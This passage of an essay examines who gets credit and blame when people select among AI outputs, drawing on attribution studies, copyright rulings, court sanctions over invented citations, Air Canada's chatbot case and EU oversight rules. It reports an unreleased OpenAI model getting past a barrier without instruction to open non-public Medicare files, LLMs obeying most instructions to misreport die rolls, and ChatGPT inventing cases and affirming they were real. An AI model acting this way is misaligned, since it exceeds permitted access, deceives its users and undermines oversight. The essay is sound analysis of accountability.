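The closest evidence on how people credit selection is indirect. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues in which people attributed less authorship and responsibility to creators who had more help. This effect didn't depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. The paper also cites 2020 work by Epstein and colleagues suggesting that when people read about AI as an autonomous agent, they shift some credit from the artist to the developer, even if the artist made the final selection. So selection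 doesn't fully protect an artist's credit, but this evidence doesn't show whether people give more credit for careful selection than for careless selection.

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found that people felt more ownership of generated text when they felt more in control of the interaction and the content. Someone who compares twenty versions might feel that the text is theirs, even if nobody else agrees.

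A direct test could give everyone the same finished roster and vary only how the manager arrived at it:

1. She generates one roster and posts it.
2. She generates twenty and posts the first.
3. She generates twenty, compares them for four hours, and chooses the only one that pairs each new nurse with an experienced one.
4. She compares twenty for four hours, but they turn out to be equally good.

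Half the participants would read that the month went well and half that a tired nurse made a mistake. Everyone would rate the manager on a single scale from strong blame to strong credit, which avoids having to compare two scales. If version 3 earned more credit than version 2, people would be rewarding careful selection. If version 4 earned as much as version 3, they would be rewarding the manager's effort, whether or not it improved the result. The study would need about 1,400 people, or 175 in each of the eight groups, to detect an effect about half as large as the smallest significant loss of credit in Robin's case.

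### Getting a result without asking for it

A manager could also use selection to avoid responsibility. Suppose she wants the newest nurses to work most of the nights because they complain least, but she doesn't want to write that down as a rule. If she asks an AI for twenty rosters and one happens to give the newest nurses most of the nights, she can post that roster without ever having asked for that arrangement.

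Experiments on cheating suggest that this would tempt some people. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who always reported a six got 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated this to a machine in one of three ways, and the share who stayed honest depended heavily on how they delegated.

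| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for what to report after each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing one of three datasets to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The figures were almost the same in a second experiment among people who chose to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method of lying to the machine and does not have to spell out the lie, as they would by writing "if the roll is 2, report 6".

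Choosing a dataset is the closest parallel to choosing among AI-generated options. One dataset reported every die roll truthfully, one inflated some of the rolls, and one always reported a six. People could see the cheating in the examples, and a separate check showed that they generally understood what the machine would learn from each dataset. About half still chose a dishonest dataset, while about a quarter wrote a dishonest rule. People seem to have found it easier to select something dishonest that somebody else had prepared than to write it themselves.

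The comparison is imperfect because the methods offered different numbers of dishonest options. Two of the three datasets involved cheating. The dial had seven settings, so if only the most accurate one counted as honest, a random setting would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues also compared the reported numbers, a measure that doesn't depend on how they sorted people into categories.

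Participants took advantage of the vaguer methods when they had them, but the vagueness didn't make them more likely to delegate. When delegation was optional, about half of them delegated, regardless of which method they had. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to.

Machines obeyed more readily than people. Many people refused instructions to cheat fully, even though obeying paid them more. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Explicitly banning misreporting reduced their compliance, though newer models might behave differently. On the ward, a deputy told to overload the newest nurses might object, and the manager loses that check if the program draws up the roster.

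Together with Carro and Lagnado's results, this suggests that vague delegation can make it easier for people to get a dishonest result and can also reduce the blame they receive from observers when the machine chose the method. Neither team tested people selecting from finished outputs, though. A finished roster leaves less room for excuses than a dial does, because anyone can count the nights in the roster the manager posted. It is much harder to prove that she posted it *because* the newest nurses wouldn't complain.

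### What common opinion can settle

These findings are evidence about social practice, so they help predict how nurses will react to a generated roster, what a hospital's lawyers will advise, and which excuses people will try. They can also be relevant to who is liable, because American jurors decide whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would. In Germany, court-appointed experts have more influence over that decision, which is why Tacconelli's team surveyed German doctors.

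Some of the results show why people's opinions can't settle who deserves blame. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI that chose to hack the accounts as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plan, the blame people assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had given the same instruction and known the same things. How much blame the user deserved can't have depended on whether the AI was described as one system or two.

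People may also adjust their findings to get the outcome they want. Nguyen and colleagues told some of their mock jurors that a victim who was at least 50 per cent at fault would receive nothing. One juror then cut the victim's share of the fault from 50 to 49 per cent but gave the same reasons as before, so the rule presumably prompted the change. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed a legal threshold after jurors learned about it.

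Surveys can still draw attention to a reason that philosophers have missed. The British participants who blamed Robin more for using AI may have thought that skimming a post is more careless when nobody wrote it with care. Someone else could argue that Robin is more to blame when Robin personally wrote every false sentence. Choosing between those arguments requires working out what Robin could have known and checked in each case, and a larger sample wouldn't help with that.

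## What courts, regulators and incidents show

Unlike survey participants, judges and regulators have to settle disagreements about AI outputs, such as whether a picture has an owner or whether an injured person is compensated. So far, people who select an AI output have gained little ownership of it but a great deal of responsibility for it.

### Six hundred prompts and one picture

In 2022 Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He had prompted the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times, chosen the result he liked best, and altered it with Photoshop and enlarging software. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the whole picture as his, and he sued its head, Shira Perlmutter.

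The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) rejects "authorship by adoption", the idea that a user becomes the author of an output by judging and accepting it. Some commenters had argued for this idea, and one compared a user who keeps prompting to a painter who keeps dabbing until the canvas looks right. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel. The law professor Daniel Gervais said that if he went to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and found one that fit his idea, he wouldn't be its author.

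The Office sided with the critics. Copyright protects the particular form somebody gives to an idea, and the Office thinks a prompt supplies only the idea. As a test, it asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday paper. Gemini produced one, but the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or mention the human hand that held the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat. On this view, prompting hundreds of times doesn't help, because US copyright isn't granted for hard work and each attempt only produces another chance result.

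The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) likens Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, looks at several attempts and accepts one. Allen argues that photographers own their lucky shots. The government replies that a photographer chooses things like the pose and the lighting, and owns only what comes from those choices.

The dice comparison suits someone who enters the same prompt 624 times. Allen says he revised his, so the last one presumably contained what he had learned from the failures, even if the first 623 had no effect on how Midjourney processed it. The government's lawyers see no sign that they did. Allen's account would be easier to believe if he had shown the Office his prompts, but he declined because he said it might be like explaining a magic trick.

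The lawyers also point out that the case doesn't concern newer generators, which let people edit a picture step by step in ordinary language. Law360's case page for *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no ruling as of June 2026, so the arguments against Allen are still one side's position.

### Why arranging counts for more

Kristina Kashtanova used Midjourney to illustrate the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, entering "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In 2023 the US Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the way the pictures and text were selected and arranged on each page, but not of the individual pictures.

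Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI company Invoke, obtained a copyright registration for a single picture on the same principle. *A Single Piece of American Cheese* began as an AI-generated image. Using a technique called inpainting, Keirsey marked areas of the image, had the software generate replacements, and selected among them. Invoke claimed rights in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the pieces, but not in the pieces themselves. The Office refused registration in August 2024 but granted it on 30 January 2025. The changes took about ten minutes, according to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025).

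Neither man could own what the machine generated, which helps explain why ten minutes of inpainting earned a registration and 624 prompts didn't. The Office had offered to register Allen's own alterations if he gave up his claim to the Midjourney image underneath, but he declined. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) says an arrangement of AI-generated material can qualify as a "compilation".

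Arithmetic helps explain the difference, although the Office doesn't argue this way. Someone with twenty generated pictures can select one of them in twenty ways. If she selects eight and puts them in order to tell a story, she can make about five billion sequences. A person who inpaints ten areas of a picture, with four candidates for each, is choosing among about a million possible pictures. The more possibilities there are, the more the result can owe to the person. Selecting a single output also leaves it as the machine generated it, whereas no single output contained the sequence or the composite before someone made it.

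*AI generated image received copyright registration based on selection coordination and arrangement* (2025), on Edward Lee's site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, objects that inpainting is also prompting. It argues that the Copyright Office should ask only whether someone made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. The objection is right about each piece of Keirsey's picture, because he accepted each piece just as Allen accepted his image. But Keirsey's selections accumulated in one picture, while the images Allen rejected contributed nothing to his final one except through whatever he learned from them.

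The protection is also narrow. Someone who copied one panel of the comic without its words would probably copy nothing that Kashtanova's copyright covers. The Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements.

The ward manager doesn't want to own a roster, but the distinction between combining rosters and choosing one may affect the credit she gets. Her colleagues could see her judgement in a thirteenth roster built from the best weeks of several others, but not in number seven posted as it was, even if choosing it had taken her longer.

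### Washington and Beijing

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author of the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 2025, holding that a human being must be the author in the first instance. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused, without comment, to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

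That refusal leaves the appeal ruling in place but doesn't endorse it, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the issue in a later case. Thaler also wasn't claiming to have made the picture with a tool, so it remains open how much a person has to contribute, which is the main point of The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*. The article also describes a Munich court that refused to protect AI images because they were generic and nobody had reworked them, but left room for protecting images with substantial human input.

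The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result on facts closer to Allen's. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li sued someone for using, without permission, an image he had made with the generator Stable Diffusion. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, the court found that Li's selection of over 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his "intellectual achievements", and treated him as the author. Li had entered about a quarter as many prompts as Allen. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts. Japan's official guidelines also list the number of attempts and the user's selection among outputs as factors to consider.

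The American officials and the Chinese judges agree that an author has to be human, but they disagree about whether someone who repeatedly looks at an output and changes the request is creating the picture or only choosing it.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Copyright law focuses on who made a work because it exists to encourage people to make things. In cases about a harmful document, courts care more about who used it.

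In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents to support a passenger's injury claim against an airline. It supplied several that didn't exist, and when he asked whether they were real, it replied that they were. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of them. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over what they file. He judged them more harshly because they kept defending the cases after the airline's lawyers couldn't find them.

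LoDuca hadn't used ChatGPT, but he was responsible because he had signed the filing, and he could have checked the cases in minutes. A London court went further in 2025, in the case of a solicitor who had relied on AI-assisted research by his client, Hamad Al-Haroun. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client accepted responsibility, but the judges still referred the solicitor to his regulator, because checking the law was the solicitor's job.

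The researcher Damien Charlotin's online database lists many hundreds of decisions about invented material in court filings. The decisions show how courts respond, but not how often lawyers make the mistake, since nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer used AI and checked every citation. They also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but if a lawyer files the weakest of ten sound arguments, the judge never sees the other nine.

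### When every option was acceptable

Courts sometimes have to judge a choice among acceptable options, and they have long been lenient about it. In New York, a judge may tell the jury in a medical negligence case that a doctor isn't liable for a mere error of judgement. In *Nestorowich v. Ricotta* (2002), the state's highest court limited this instruction to cases with evidence that the doctor considered and chose among several medically acceptable treatments.

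The business judgement rule gives company directors similar protection, provided that they informed themselves before deciding. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved its sale in a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Delaware's supreme court held that they had lost the rule's protection, even though the sale price was well above the market price.

Both rules are much older than generative AI, and it isn't clear how courts would apply them to options from a machine. By analogy, though, the manager would be safest if she had read the twelve rosters and could show that she compared them. A manager who posted the same roster because it came first couldn't claim to have used any judgement for the rule to protect. The difference between choosing and picking can therefore matter in law, even when the result is identical.

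### "The AI did it" as a defence

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The advice was wrong, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650, plus interest and fees.

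The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a "remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

No Air Canada employee had selected or seen the chatbot's false answer. The airline owed the money because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether anyone there deserved blame, and its decision doesn't bind other courts.

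California has put a similar idea into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the patient who got the wrong dose sued a Californian hospital, the hospital couldn't argue that its program had drawn up the roster on its own. It could still argue that tiredness didn't cause the nurse's mistake, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the software company was more at fault.

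AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. It may matter most in jury trials, because defendants in California now have less opportunity to get jurors to blame the AI, as some of the mock jurors did.

### Authors who can answer

Scientific journals define an author partly by accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or critically revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work. After several papers listed ChatGPT as an author, the journal *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it wouldn't accept AI tools as authors, because they can't take responsibility for the work. The committee adopted a similar rule that May.

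Under the journals' rule, a chatbot can't be an author however much it contributed to a paper, and the researchers who approved its text must answer for it. Under American copyright law, those researchers might not count as authors of that text. The two rules are compatible because journals want someone to question when a result looks wrong, while copyright law determines who may stop others from copying the text.

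The journals also don't accept approval alone as grounds for authorship. A department head who only signs off on a paper meets at most two of the four conditions. Editors were trying to stop this kind of honorary authorship long before chatbots.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Naming a person helps little if she has no real chance to object. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

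- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

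The Act's high-risk list includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that allocates nurses' shifts this way could therefore count as high-risk, but one that only checks headcounts probably wouldn't.

These duties were due to begin for most listed uses in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, hospitals can treat Article 14 as a guide to good practice, but nobody can enforce it against them.

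The article gives the manager some protection. A hospital that named her as overseer but gave her ten minutes for twelve rosters couldn't claim to have supported her. In that respect the article resembles the philosophers' idea of meaningful human control. But it requires only that she be able to override the program, not that she compare its options. The duty to help overseers stay aware of over-reliance also looks weak, given how little a warning helped the students in the product-design experiment.

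### How much a person has to add

In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people on the decision of an AI alone. The ban's effect will depend heavily on how "alone" is interpreted. European judges have already had to interpret a similar word in EU data protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

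In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal ruled that Uber had made automated decisions when it cut off several drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber told the court that its staff had reviewed the findings, but the court held that their part was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score when it refuses a loan.

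Neither court accepted the presence of a person as proof that a person had made the decision. California judges don't have to follow these rulings, but if they interpret the state's ban the same way, a manager's click on "approve" for a generated list of dismissals wouldn't be enough to comply with it. The judges would also need evidence of what the manager did before clicking.

### Statutes against AI personhood

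Some American states have also ruled out AI systems answering for themselves in court. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI systems as legal persons in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing a company.

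A legislature could pass or repeal these laws without any finding about what AI systems can understand. The laws group AI with rivers and lakes, which suggests that some legislators were thinking at least as much about legal rights for nature, such as those of New Zealand's Whanganui River, as about chatbots. In practice they support the same policy as AB 316, because a company can't tell an injured person to sue an AI that the law doesn't recognise as a defendant.

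### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files on a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating the model at the time, and says the model was searching for answers and reached no personal health records. According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which relays a report in The Guardian, the model tried to get past a digital barrier without being instructed to. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the model opened both public and non-public files.

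OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents had broken into the technology firm Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public later that month. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

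OpenAI's Kwon began by apologizing to Australia's AI inquiry. "Our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to," he said, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and accepted that waiting had been a mistake. OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, he said, even with partial information.

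Nobody at OpenAI had selected the act. The manager can approve or reject the rosters she reads, but nobody at the company was given a list of possible actions, and nobody knew about the files for weeks. If people were responsible only for the particular outputs they chose, Kwon would have had nothing to answer for.

Kwon answered as an officer of the company, and most of what he had to explain was human conduct. People had decided to test the model in conditions where it could reach outside websites. They hadn't noticed where it went, and they took weeks to tell the Australian government once they found out. The delay was plainly a choice, and Kwon gave a reason for it that the committee could examine and reject. The committee couldn't have got such a reason from the model, which might have produced an explanation of why it passed the barrier but couldn't have changed how OpenAI reports breaches.

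OpenAI has also taken on some of the repair work. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and is spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. That is a real cost, though the company also has its own reasons to find out what its agents did.

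In this case the blame went to a senior OpenAI executive rather than the nearest human, presumably whoever ran the evaluation. It didn't go to the company's head, Sam Altman, because he declined to appear. An apology is also an easy form of accountability for a large company. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", but neither she nor Albanese had yet imposed a penalty. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts showed delays and worries in Canberra too.

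Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. Lists of AI incidents contain only what somebody noticed and disclosed, so they can't show how often agents do such things. Australia is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which would make the record more complete, though companies could still report only what they had found.

At the time of the hearing, the government was also reviewing whether the breach had violated Australian law. A court could rule on that question, and even order OpenAI to pay, without deciding whether anyone at the company deserved blame for what the agent did on 18 June.
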